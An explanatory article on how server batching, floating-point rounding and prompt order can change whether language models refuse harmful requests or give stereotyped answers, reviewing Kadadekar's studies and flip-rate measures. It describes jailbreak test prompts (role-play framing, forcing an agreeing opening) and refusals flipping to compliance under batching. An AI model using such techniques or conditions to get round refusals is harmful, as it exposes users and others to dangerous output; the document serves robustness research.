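# How batch composition and prompt ordering change refusal and bias behaviour in language models

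## What do batching, prompt order, refusal and bias mean here?

Batch composition is the set of other requests that a server processes together with a given request. Prompt order is the order of the parts of a prompt, such as the answer options in a multiple-choice question. Changing either leaves the user's question the same, but it can alter whether the model refuses a harmful request or which answer it picks in a test for social bias. Safety evaluations often send each request alone and assume the result also holds on a busy server. Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher, set out to test this assumption in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*.

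Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026), one of the longer reports behind Kadadekar's paper, gives an invented example. A server runs a harmful request alone. The word that would open a refusal scores 3.21 and the word that would open an answer scores 3.18, so the model refuses. The server then runs the same request in a batch, with the same settings and model weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Rounding error in the batched computation shifts the two scores to 3.19 and 3.20, and the model answers. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) illustrates such a change with a reply that began "I cannot assist" and now begins "Sure, here is how to...".

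### How a model writes a reply, and why servers batch

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model takes the prompt and everything written so far and scores every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model uses these scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the reply reaches a limit (256 tokens in Kadadekar's first two studies). Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

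Greedy decoding means always picking the token with the highest score. Sampling instead draws the token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. Deployed services usually sample, typically at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.7 according to Banterhearts Research Lab. Kadadekar used greedy decoding throughout so that random draws could not cause a reply to change. This makes his experiments less realistic. They isolate the effect of the batch, but they do not show how large it is compared with the variation that users already see from sampling.

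Servers compute requests together because it is much more efficient. A graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, and one fetch can serve many requests. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), from the same project, timed a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters on a laptop GPU. Each request took about 550 milliseconds alone and about 673 milliseconds in a group of 32, but grouping raised the GPU's output from 1.8 to 47.5 replies per second.

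In static batching, the simplest arrangement, the server fills a batch and finishes every reply in it before starting the next. In continuous batching, requests join the running batch as they arrive and leave as they finish. vLLM, the open-source serving program Kadadekar used for batching experiments, does this by default. The other requests in the batch may therefore change while the server generates a reply, and their number depends on current traffic. Users cannot see or control any of this. Willison (2025) quotes the central claim of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) that nearly all model services give varying answers chiefly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies.

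### Batch size, batch composition and batch prompting

Batch size is the number of separate requests a server processes together. Kadadekar ran the same prompts at batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Batch composition means which other requests are in the batch, at a given batch size. Banterhearts Research Lab fixed the size at eight, with one target prompt and seven fillers, and varied the fillers: seven benign requests, seven jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), four benign requests with three jailbreaks, or seven prompts that tend to draw refusals. In a fifth condition, the target ran alone. The target alone and the target among seven jailbreaks differ in both batch size and composition, so only a comparison between full batches isolates the effect of composition.

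The model processes each request using only that request's text, whatever else is in the batch. The server stores each request's intermediate results in separate blocks of memory, and the computation for one request never reads another's blocks. The requests share only the large matrix multiplications with the model's weights. A jailbreak in one request therefore cannot act as an instruction or argument in another. At most, it can change the rounding in the other request's computation.

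In batch prompting, a user writes several questions into one prompt. The model reads them all before it answers, so the content of one question can affect the answer to another, even when the server is processing no other requests (a batch size of 1). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches*, credit the technique to Cheng and colleagues (2023) and give cost as the reason for it, since instructions and worked examples need to appear only once instead of before each question. One of their sample prompts lists a harmful question, then "2x5?", then "90+6?".

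The terms used in the literature make it easy to confuse batching with batch prompting. Kim and colleagues use "batch size" to mean the number of questions in a prompt, which is unrelated to the number of requests on a GPU. Chimeraforge reports a "prompt-list" test that sounds like batch prompting but is ordinary batching. The experimenter sends the server a list of separate prompts in one call, and the model reads each by itself. The test is meant to rule out an effect of arrival times, which could influence the results when the experimenter sends a group of individual requests at the same moment.

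### What can change place in a prompt

A new prompt order, unlike a new batch size, gives the model a different input. The same sentences in another sequence are another string of tokens, and the model can respond differently to them even if every calculation is exact. Several parts of a prompt can move:

- The answer options of a multiple-choice question. Three options have 6 possible orders, four have 24. An option that moves usually takes a new letter too, so a careful test has to separate a preference for the first place from a preference for the letter A.
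- The worked examples, meaning pairs of questions and answers that stand before the real question to show the model what to do.
- The questions in a batch prompt, where a harmful question may come first, last or somewhere between.
- The instructions, which may stand before or after the material they apply to.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it is listed, regardless of what it says. It is unrelated to prejudice but can be mistaken for it. If the stereotyped answer is often in the position a model favours, the model will look more prejudiced than it is. A request's position in a server's batch is different from an answer's position in a list. Banterhearts Research Lab recorded which of the eight batch positions the target occupied, but that position is only a row in the GPU's calculation and doesn't appear in the prompt.

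### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and compliance is a reply that goes ahead with it. For the large runs, Kadadekar used a program that classifies each reply by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I won't". The two labels don't cover replies that hedge, or that warn and then partly help, which Chimeraforge lists as a limitation of its results.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. A typical example is refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. A change from compliance to refusal makes a model less helpful if the request is harmless, but corrects a mistake if the request is harmful. Banterhearts Research Lab describes such a change as a false positive that makes the model less helpful, although the project's refusal prompts ask for harm. Kadadekar's paper mentions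 controls for over-refusal and cites XSTest, a benchmark built to measure it, but none of the six test sets in its appendix is designed to measure over-refusal, so his studies cannot show whether batching makes models refuse more harmless requests.

### Kadadekar's four studies and their test questions

Much of the evidence on batch size and batch composition comes from four studies that Sahil Kadadekar combined into one paper in May 2026. The local study ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at different batch sizes. The fifteen-model study repeated this across more model families. The title of its report gives 18 models, but the pooled figures exclude an extension with three larger models of 7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. The composition study varied the other requests in the batch. The kernel test reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the local study, with and without a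 batch-invariant kernel, a GPU routine that computes the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. The paper was accepted by the Hypothesis Testing Workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference; ICML (2026) dates the workshop to 11 July. Most of the detail is in longer technical reports on the project's own website, under the names Banterhearts Research Lab and Chimeraforge, which have not been peer reviewed. Kadadekar names himself as sole author in *Papers*, the website's list of publications. The current composition report replaces a version that the lab retracted because it omitted a finding that qualified the headline result and because some of its statistics could not be traced to the raw analysis file.

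The local, fifteen-model and composition studies use the same six sets of prompts, and the kernel test reuses prompts from those sets. In the fifteen-model study, each model answered 953 prompts at every batch size in the main sweep.

| Test set | Prompts | What the model has to do | What counts as safe or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 | respond to an openly harmful request | a refusal |
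| Jailbreak prompts | 120 | respond to a harmful request in disguise | a refusal |
| BBQ | 198 | choose among three answers about people | an answer that avoids the stereotype |
| TruthfulQA | 50 | answer a question that invites a popular error | a reply that agrees with the known true answers |
| MMLU | 285 | choose among four answers on an academic or professional subject | the right letter |
| ARC-Challenge | 200 | choose an answer to a school science question | the right letter |

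AdvBench requests have explicit aims; a request to write malware is typical. Prompts in the jailbreak set have similar aims but use techniques such as framing the request as role-play or instructing the model to begin its reply with words of agreement.

BBQ (Parrish et al., 2022) tests for social bias, meaning here a tendency to give the stereotyped answer when the text does not support it. An item in its style might read: "A retired teacher and a student were setting up a printer. Who needed help with the instructions?" The options are the retired teacher, the student, and "cannot be determined". The question is ambiguous, so only the third option is right, and "the retired teacher" is the stereotyped answer. A disambiguated version adds that the student could not follow the manual and the retired teacher explained it. The right answer is then the student, and a model that still names the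 teacher gives the stereotyped answer despite the text. In other disambiguated items, the facts agree with the stereotype and the stereotyped answer is correct. The scoring function that Chimeraforge describes takes in the reply, the options and the positions of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, but not the correct answer, so it measures whether a model avoids the stereotype rather than whether it answers correctly.

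One TruthfulQA question is what happens to a person who swallows watermelon seeds. The scorer compares the reply with lists of true and false answers. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are capability controls, made up of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions run under the same conditions as the safety questions. If the answers to these questions change as often as the refusals do, batching disturbs the model's output in general, not safety behaviour in particular.

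The comparison needs a consistent category for TruthfulQA, but the sources classify it differently. The appendix of Kadadekar's paper lists it under capability, while the technical reports list it under safety and include it in their total of 468 safety prompts. Of those 468, only the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts (47%) ask for something the model should refuse. Banterhearts Research Lab nonetheless calls the pooled share of safe replies the "refusal rate", so a fall in that rate may mean that the model answered a harmful request, endorsed a stereotype or repeated a popular error.

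## Why can other requests in a batch change an answer?

In the invented example of two nearly tied scores, rounding error in a batched computation turned a refusal into an answer. This error changes with the batch because the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the batch's size.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in exact arithmetic. In Horace He's example, a decimal format that keeps three digits stores the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

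Language models usually run in 16-bit formats. One of them, float16, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only even numbers. The exact sum of 2048 and 1 is 2049, halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. The order of addition then decides the result:

- (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048
- 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

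Longer sums have more possible results. In one of He's tests, a computer added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

### How batch size changes the order

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of many products of a token's values and the model's weights. A large batch has enough of these sums to give every GPU core whole sums to compute. A single request would leave many cores idle, so the GPU routine may split each sum into pieces, compute them on different cores and add the partial totals at the end. This changes how the additions are grouped, as in the example above. GPUs also have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, each with its own internal order, and routines often use different instructions for small batches. The same problem affects normalisation,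 which rescales a token's values, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, because both add up long lists. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about another open-source serving program, gives the same explanation.

Batching can change the calculation used to process a request, though each calculation gives the same result every time it runs. Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because GPU cores may finish in an unpredictable order. He then multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results differed, and rerunning the test gives the same difference.

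*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports this picture with measurements made mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same number of changed tokens and the same spread of score shifts, which suggests that the software used one summation rule for all three. The typical shift varied by only 3% between batch sizes of 2 and 64, so there is no reason to expect the disturbance to grow steadily with batch size.

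Batching has no effect at some combinations of text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, it changed nothing at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With texts of 384 tokens, it shifted the scores at more than half of the steps for batch sizes of 8 and 16, but at none for 32. Someone who tested only one length and one batch size could easily conclude that batching never affects the model.

### When a small shift changes a token

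The model's raw score for each token is called a logit, and the logit gap is the difference between the two highest. If g is the gap when the request runs alone and δ is the change caused by batching, the token flips under greedy decoding when g + δ falls below zero. If batching moves no logit by more than ε, the gap can shrink by at most 2ε, because the leading token's logit can fall by ε while the runner-up's rises by ε. Batching therefore can't flip the token if the gap is wider than 2ε. In the earlier example, where a refusal led by 3.21 to 3.18, the gap was 0.03 and batching changed it by −0.04, so the token flipped.

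Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often this happens. They took fixed-length passages from Wikipedia articles and had the model score the next token at every position. Because the passage supplied the text, a flip at one position could not affect the next. They ran each passage alone, alone again as an identity control, and then in a batch of 32. In float16, batching flipped 62 of 32,640 decision steps (0.19%), and the identity control had no flips. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps with a gap below 0.05, so 4.41% of those steps flipped. None of the other 31,235 steps flipped, including 1,158 with gaps between 0.05 and 0.1.

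The limit of 0.05 belongs to that model and that number format. On another GPU, the same test in three formats gave these results:

| Number format | Stored fraction bits | Smallest change in the gap | Token flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

Bfloat16 is the other common 16-bit format. It covers a wider range of values than float16 but stores three fewer bits of detail, so its rounding steps are 2³ = 8 times as large, which matches the ratio in the table. The larger steps make wider gaps vulnerable too. When a version of the model wrote answers to school maths problems in bfloat16, half of the flips occurred at gaps of 0.125 or more, and the widest was 0.5. Changing the format alone can also change a reply. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models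 in both 16-bit formats on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and the test.

The best figures for larger models come from *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which tested five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in bfloat16 on two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks. *MarginGate* compared each batched reply with a reference reply that did not depend on the batch, and counted only the steps up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. The share of steps that flipped ranged from 0.32%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to 1.27%, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no clear trend by size. Most of the gap between these rates and the 0.19% for the half-billion-parameter model probably comes from the number format, since in bfloat16 that model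 flipped on 320 of 32,640 steps, or 0.98%, which is well inside the *MarginGate* range. Kadadekar's fifteen-model study used float16, so 0.19% is the better guide to it.

Chu and colleagues also found that most, but not all, flips happen at near ties. In four of their five models, the token that replaced the original was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. In the fifth, a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the replacements ranked below the top 50. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the other four, the researchers rechecked every step with a gap below 2 and corrected any flips, yet 1.7% of the replies still differed from the reference, so a few flips must have happened at wider gaps. A small logit gap is therefore a good warning sign, but a wide gap does not guarantee that the token will stay the same.

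### From one token to a different reply

A flip changes the text that every later step builds on. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that the model stores for each token. Their distance from the reference stayed small and steady until the first flip, then jumped, by a factor of 41 for one of the stored quantities in the Llama model. The reply therefore branches at a single token rather than drifting gradually as rounding errors build up.

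Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens there were 80 different replies. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so a changed token can alter the wording without changing the meaning.

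Rare flips still affect many answers because each answer has many tokens. In the maths test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 197 of about 30,000 steps (roughly 0.65%) differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. The average answer was 119 tokens long, so if every step had the same independent chance of flipping, about 54% of answers would contain at least one flip. In the test, 53.8% of the 256 answers differed.

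Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering have even more opportunities to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of thought. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which summarises their results, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. Those runs also varied the type and number of GPUs, so batch size accounts for only part of the variation.

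The opening words of a reply matter most for refusals, because a reply usually continues as it began. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that models with a narrow gap between refusing and complying tokens should be more sensitive to batching, but it presents this as a reason for its experiments, not as a measured result. If this is right, batching can change a refusal only when the model was already close to answering.

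Some evidence suggests that the batch hardly changes how a model represents a request internally. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding by Khatri and Chan that batch size has little effect on a model's activations, the values it computes internally, as it reads the prompt. This fits the explanation that the batch tips the model between two answers that were almost equally likely, but not the explanation that it makes a harmful request look harmless.

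These token-flip rates cannot be converted into a rate of changed refusals, because they come from encyclopaedia articles, maths and programming. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested harmful requests. Many flips would also not change whether a reply is labelled a refusal. "I cannot" may become "I can't", and a reply that begins "Sure" may still turn into a refusal one sentence later. How often batching changes a refusal depends on how often a refusing and a complying opening are almost equally likely, which has to be measured on the refusal prompts themselves.

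### Why the neighbours' wording should not matter in a dense model

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. In such a model, a request's logits depend only on its own values and the order in which the GPU adds them. *LLM-42* (Gond et al., 2026) notes that the values of the other tokens in the batch do not affect the result.

The order in which the GPU adds numbers depends on how much work it does in one pass, so the number and length of the other requests in the batch can change an answer, but their wording should not. If an experimenter replaces seven recipe prompts with seven jailbreak prompts of the same lengths, the target request's logits should be identical to the last bit. A single reproducible difference would show that something other than the order of addition affects the logits.

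*RaMP* (2026) describes how each pass on a busy server handles one token for every request that is generating a reply, together with pieces of any newly arrived prompts. A long prompt can therefore add far more work to a pass than a short one. The wording of a request can also have an indirect effect, by changing the length of the reply. If the model refuses a neighbouring request in twenty tokens, that request leaves the batch early, while one that it answers may stay for hundreds of tokens, so the two batches end up differing in size. A fair test therefore has to match the lengths of the replies as well as the prompts, or record the batch at every step. A request's position in the batch usually doesn't affect the result, because most matrix routines compute a row the same way wherever it is placed, but according to He, this does not hold for a design called stream-k.

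In most of Chu and colleagues' runs, the batch contained copies of a single prompt, and 0.48% of steps flipped in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they filled the batch with different maths problems, 0.53% flipped. The similar rates agree with the prediction but do not test it strictly, because the researchers compared overall rates and the mixed prompts also differed in length. Kadadekar's composition study, covered in a later section, directly varied the content of the other requests in the batch.

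### The exception: mixture-of-experts models with limited capacity

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few, often two or eight. The layer's output is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs. This lets a model have a very large number of weights while using only some of them for each token.

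Trouble can arise when too many tokens go to the same expert. Some systems set a limit, or capacity, on how many tokens each expert will process. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) sets it as the average load multiplied by a chosen factor:

capacity = factor × (tokens in the group × experts per token) ÷ number of experts

Suppose a pass contains 64 tokens, the layer has 8 experts, and each token goes to 2 of them. The average load is 16 tokens per expert, and with a capacity factor of 1 that is also the limit. If the router sends 20 tokens to one expert, 4 of them continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution. If the other requests in the batch are then replaced with the same number of requests of the same length, but most of their tokens go to different experts, the first expert might receive only 12 tokens and process them all. A token from the target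 request could therefore be processed by that expert in the second batch but not in the first, only because the text of the other requests changed.

Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when a group contains tokens from different inputs, the tokens compete for places. As a result, repeating the same batch gives the same results, but the result for one input can change when the rest of the batch changes. A text's content also affects where its tokens go. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that, in traces of two language models, a single repeated token used only a handful of experts, while highly varied text used almost all of them.

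Dropping a token from an expert can change the output much more than rounding does. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, He, Cai and colleagues (2025) limited each expert to 1.5 times the average load and dropped whichever tokens came last. The average score over eight benchmarks fell from 64.0 to 55.1. Dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores instead kept it at 63.1. Under the first rule, shuffling the requests in a batch can change which tokens are dropped. The second rule doesn't depend on order, but it still compares each token's score with those of other tokens, so the content of other requests can affect which tokens are dropped.

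How much this affects models in use depends on the server. Existing mixture-of-experts models often process every token when they generate replies, however uneven the load, according to He and colleagues. If there is no limit on how many tokens an expert can process, other requests in the batch cannot stop the target request from using that expert.

A weaker effect may remain, because the size of the batch each expert multiplies depends on where the router sends the neighbours' tokens. In an example from *RaMP* with 128 tokens and 16 experts, each expert may receive 8 tokens, or four may receive 30 each while eight receive one each. The fastest GPU routine can differ between the two cases. *RaMP* is about speed, but a different routine may also add numbers in a different order. The neighbours' wording could then change the target's rounding even when the total number of tokens stays the same.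 Rounding can also have a larger effect in these models than in dense ones, because when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can send the token to a different expert.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small comparison consistent with this. Repeated runs in varying batches produced one distinct output from Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and two from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A later test of gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model, produced an average of 3.8 distinct outputs over five repeats. Routing is a plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed for these runs because the experiment did not record which experts the router chose. An earlier count for the Qwen models, two outputs against four, did not reproduce.

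The three models in Kadadekar's local study and kernel test are all dense, so the results cannot show what happens to refusals when a server limits how many tokens each expert processes.

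## How is a flip rate defined for binary and for continuous scores?

A changed token often leaves the meaning of a reply intact, so studies of refusal compare labels for whole replies. The experimenter runs each prompt under a baseline condition, usually alone at a batch size of 1, and again under the condition of interest. A scorer labels both replies, and the item has flipped if the labels differ. This is simple for refusals, which have only two labels. It is harder for TruthfulQA and BBQ, because their scorers can return a number instead of a yes or no, and the experimenter has to decide how large a change counts as a flip.

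### Flip rate and net change

For n items, let yᵢ(b) be the label of item i under the baseline and yᵢ(c) its label under condition c. Then:

flip rate = (number of items for which yᵢ(c) ≠ yᵢ(b)) ÷ n

An unsafe-direction flip goes from refusal to compliance, and a safe-direction flip goes the other way. If U and S are the shares of all items that flip in each direction:

- flip rate = U + S
- net change in the refusal rate = S − U

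Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, first alone and then in a batch:

| | Refuses in the batch | Complies in the batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses alone | 692 | 8 | 700 |
| Complies alone | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| Total | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

Fourteen replies flipped, so the flip rate is 1.4%. Eight flips were unsafe and six were safe, so the refusal rate fell from 70.0% to 69.8%, a net change of −0.2 points. The same net change could have come from 2 flips or from 200. The net change is useful for working out how many harmful answers a service gives in total, but someone who tested a particular request and wants to rely on the result needs the flip rate.

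The net change can never be larger than the flip rate, which limits what some published tests can show. In the fifteen-model report, Banterhearts Research Lab tested whether batching moved the average safety score by less than 3 percentage points, and every comparison passed. But across the first seven models, the highest flip rate on the safety questions at any batch size in the main sweep was 0.85%. Even if every one of those flips had been unsafe, the average would have moved by less than 1 percentage point, so for these models the flip rate alone rules out a 3-point shift.

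### Where the measure comes from

The standard test for comparing paired yes/no outcomes, which McNemar published in 1947, uses only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. The composition study uses this test. In *Launch and Iterate*, Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues (2016) studied what they called prediction churn, in which a retrained classifier's predictions differ from its predecessor's. The new version may correct some of the old one's errors and make new ones. If these changes cancel out, users see different predictions with no gain in accuracy.

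*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to compressed language models, such as ones whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. A compressed model could match the original's accuracy on a benchmark and still change many individual answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The paper called these changes flips and proposed reporting them alongside accuracy. The batching studies measure flips between safe and unsafe replies, with the model itself unchanged.

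### Which way the flips go

In the example, 8 of the 14 flips were unsafe, or 57%. Banterhearts Research Lab calls this share the flip direction ratio in the composition report. It also gives an odds ratio, (b + 0.5) ÷ (c + 0.5), where b is the number of unsafe flips and c the number of safe ones. Here that is 8.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.3. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite when one of them is zero. Neither figure measures how common flips are. If nine out of ten flips are unsafe, the share is 90% whether the ten came from 100 prompts or 100,000.

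The direction of the flips also depends on how many replies could flip each way. The model in the example refused 700 requests when they ran alone and complied with 300. Batching changed 8 of the 700 refusals to compliance (1.1%) and 6 of the 300 compliant replies to refusals (2.0%). More of the flips were unsafe, but a compliant reply was more likely to flip than a refusal.

In its fifteen-model report, Banterhearts Research Lab tested whether safe flips were more common than the mix of baseline replies would produce, but it made an arithmetic mistake. In the first seven models, 69 of the 97 flips with a recorded direction (71%) were safe. The lab assumed that models complied with about 60% of the safety prompts and described this as the complement of an average safety score of about 0.65, but that complement is 0.35. On the lab's own reasoning, chance would therefore give about 35% safe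 flips, so the observed 71% is further from chance than the lab reported. The reasoning is also doubtful, because only a nearly tied reply can flip, and the near ties need not divide between refusal and compliance in the same proportion as all the replies.

The report also divides each model's flips by its "baseline refusals". For SmolLM2-1.7B this gives 9 ÷ 25, or 36%, which the lab takes to mean that batching could overturn over a third of the model's few refusals. But the refusal counts cannot come from the baseline alone, because some exceed 1,100 and there were only 468 safety prompts. The nine flips also include changes in both directions. A usable rate would divide the number of refusals that turned into compliance by the number of refusals at a batch size of 1.

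### Three definitions for a continuous score

A flip has at least three reasonable definitions when a scorer returns a number between 0 and 1. Let sᵢ(b) and sᵢ(c) be item i's scores under the baseline and the new condition.

- **Any change:** the item flips if sᵢ(c) ≠ sᵢ(b).
- **Threshold:** the item flips if one score is at or above a cut-off t and the other is below it.
- **Tolerance:** the item flips if the two scores differ by more than a chosen amount, τ.

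The table applies all three to the same five items, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1.

| Item | Baseline score | New score | Change | Any change | Crosses 0.5 | Moves by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | flip | – | – |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 | flip | flip | – |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 | flip | flip | flip |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | – | – | – |
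| All | | | mean −0.092 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The any-change rule counts item 1, which barely changed, the same as item 4, which lost more than half its score. The flip rate also depends on how finely the scorer measures. If the scorer rounded to one decimal place, items 1 and 2 would score 0.9 and 0.5 both times, and the flip rate for the same replies would fall to 20%.

A threshold suits cases where crossing it triggers something, such as a filter that blocks a reply, but it ignores how far the score moved. Item 2 flips after a change of 0.04, while an item that fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would not flip. The flip rate can also depend heavily on the threshold. With these scores, a threshold of 0.45 gives a flip rate of 20% and a threshold of 0.3 gives zero, so an experimenter who picks the threshold after seeing the data can get very different results.

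With a tolerance, small score changes don't count as flips, which helps when the scorer is noisy. But if every item's score dropped by 0.08, the flip rate at a tolerance of 0.1 would be zero even though the whole test had declined. One way to choose the tolerance is to use the identity control, which measures how much scores move when the experimenter changes nothing.

A uniform drop of that kind would show up in the mean change, which is −0.092 here, but rises and falls cancel out in the mean. If item 4 had risen from 0.35 to 0.75 instead of falling, all three flip rates would be the same, but the mean change would be +0.068. None of the three rates shows direction unless the experimenter counts rises and falls separately. The most informative report would give the mean change and the full list of item-level changes, so that readers could calculate a flip rate under any rule.

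### How the reports scored TruthfulQA and BBQ

Chimeraforge's report on the local study defines a safety flip in two ways. The table of metrics defines it as any change in an item's score from the baseline, while the glossary defines it as a change in the item's classification between refusing and complying. The two definitions agree for AdvBench and the jailbreak prompts, because a refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0. They can disagree for TruthfulQA and BBQ, whose scores the report describes as scalar, meaning they need not be 0 or 1.

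The published averages show that some TruthfulQA scores were fractions. In the smaller rerun that Chimeraforge added to the study, three models each answered 26 TruthfulQA questions alone and averaged 0.558. Over 78 answers, that comes to 43.5 points, which is impossible if every answer scores 0 or 1. The BBQ average of 0.769 comes to 60 points out of 78, so those scores may all have been whole numbers.

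The choice of definition matters when an answer can score 0.5. Under the any-change rule, an answer that moves from 0.5 to 1 has flipped. Under a threshold of 0.5, it has flipped only if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as unsafe. If 0.5 counts as safe, a drop from 0.5 to 0 is a flip instead. How the experimenter classifies 0.5 could therefore change both the number of flips and their apparent direction.

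In the fifteen-model report, Banterhearts Research Lab instead defines a flip as a change in a binary class, which is safe or unsafe for the safety questions and correct or incorrect for the others. In its methodology, the lab says it scores every safety prompt 0 or 1, with 1 for a refusal. That cannot be the whole rule, because a good answer to a BBQ question is one of three options, not a refusal. For BBQ, the lab says only that the scorer checks whether the model avoids stereotypical reasoning. For TruthfulQA, it mentions a similar approach adapted to true and false answers. The methodology gives no cut-off for either.

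The results suggest that some of these scores were fractions too. Between batch sizes of 1 and 32, the average safety score of the first seven models rose by 0.23 percentage points over 3,276 pairs of replies, so the summed scores rose by 7.5. If every score were 0 or 1, the sum would rise by a whole number, and a rise of 7 or 8 would increase the average by 0.21 or 0.24 percentage points. For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where an answer is either right or wrong, the same calculation fits a whole number at all five batch sizes.

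The lab therefore either applied an unstated cut-off when it counted flips or counted every change in score, as in the local study. The second seems more likely. The report compares two ways of sending batches to the server and lists how often the flips agreed and how often the scores agreed, and the two percentages are identical for all 14 combinations of model and batch size. A cut-off would tend to make them differ, since some scores would change without crossing it. This evidence is indirect, but the scoring code would settle the question.

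Both reports also use the words "refusal" and "compliance" for flips that have nothing to do with refusing. In the local study's rerun, Chimeraforge lists 22 of 27 safety flips as going from refusal to compliance or back. Multiplying its flip rate for each test set by the number of answers gives 12 flips on TruthfulQA, 10 on BBQ, 5 on the jailbreak prompts and none on AdvBench, so at least 17 of the 22 are changes in truthfulness or bias scores. In the fifteen-model report, the first seven models had 45 flips on refusal prompts, but 97 flips carry a refusal or compliance label, so at least 52 of those come from TruthfulQA or BBQ.

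Elsewhere in the same report, Chimeraforge uses clearer labels in an audit of changed replies from the original run. It labels 17 cases "refusal to compliance" or the reverse, and the other 32 "safety weakened" or "safety strengthened". These counts predate a correction to the scorer, but the labels distinguish a harmful answer from a common misconception about watermelon seeds.

### Why BBQ's own bias score has no item-level flip

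Parrish and colleagues, who created BBQ, summarise a model's bias with a score for a whole set of questions. They leave out the answers that choose "unknown" and calculate:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score runs from −1, if every answer other than "unknown" goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every one follows it. For ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, the score is multiplied by the share of questions the model got wrong. A model that usually answers "unknown" then gets a score near zero even if its few mistakes all follow the stereotype.

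Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 80 "unknown", 12 stereotyped and 8 anti-stereotyped answers. The first step gives 2 × 12/20 − 1 = 0.2, and multiplying by the error rate of 0.2 gives 0.04. If batching changes one answer from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped and another from anti-stereotyped to stereotyped, two answers have changed but the score is still 0.04. A single answer has no bias score of its own, because its effect on the total depends on the other 99.

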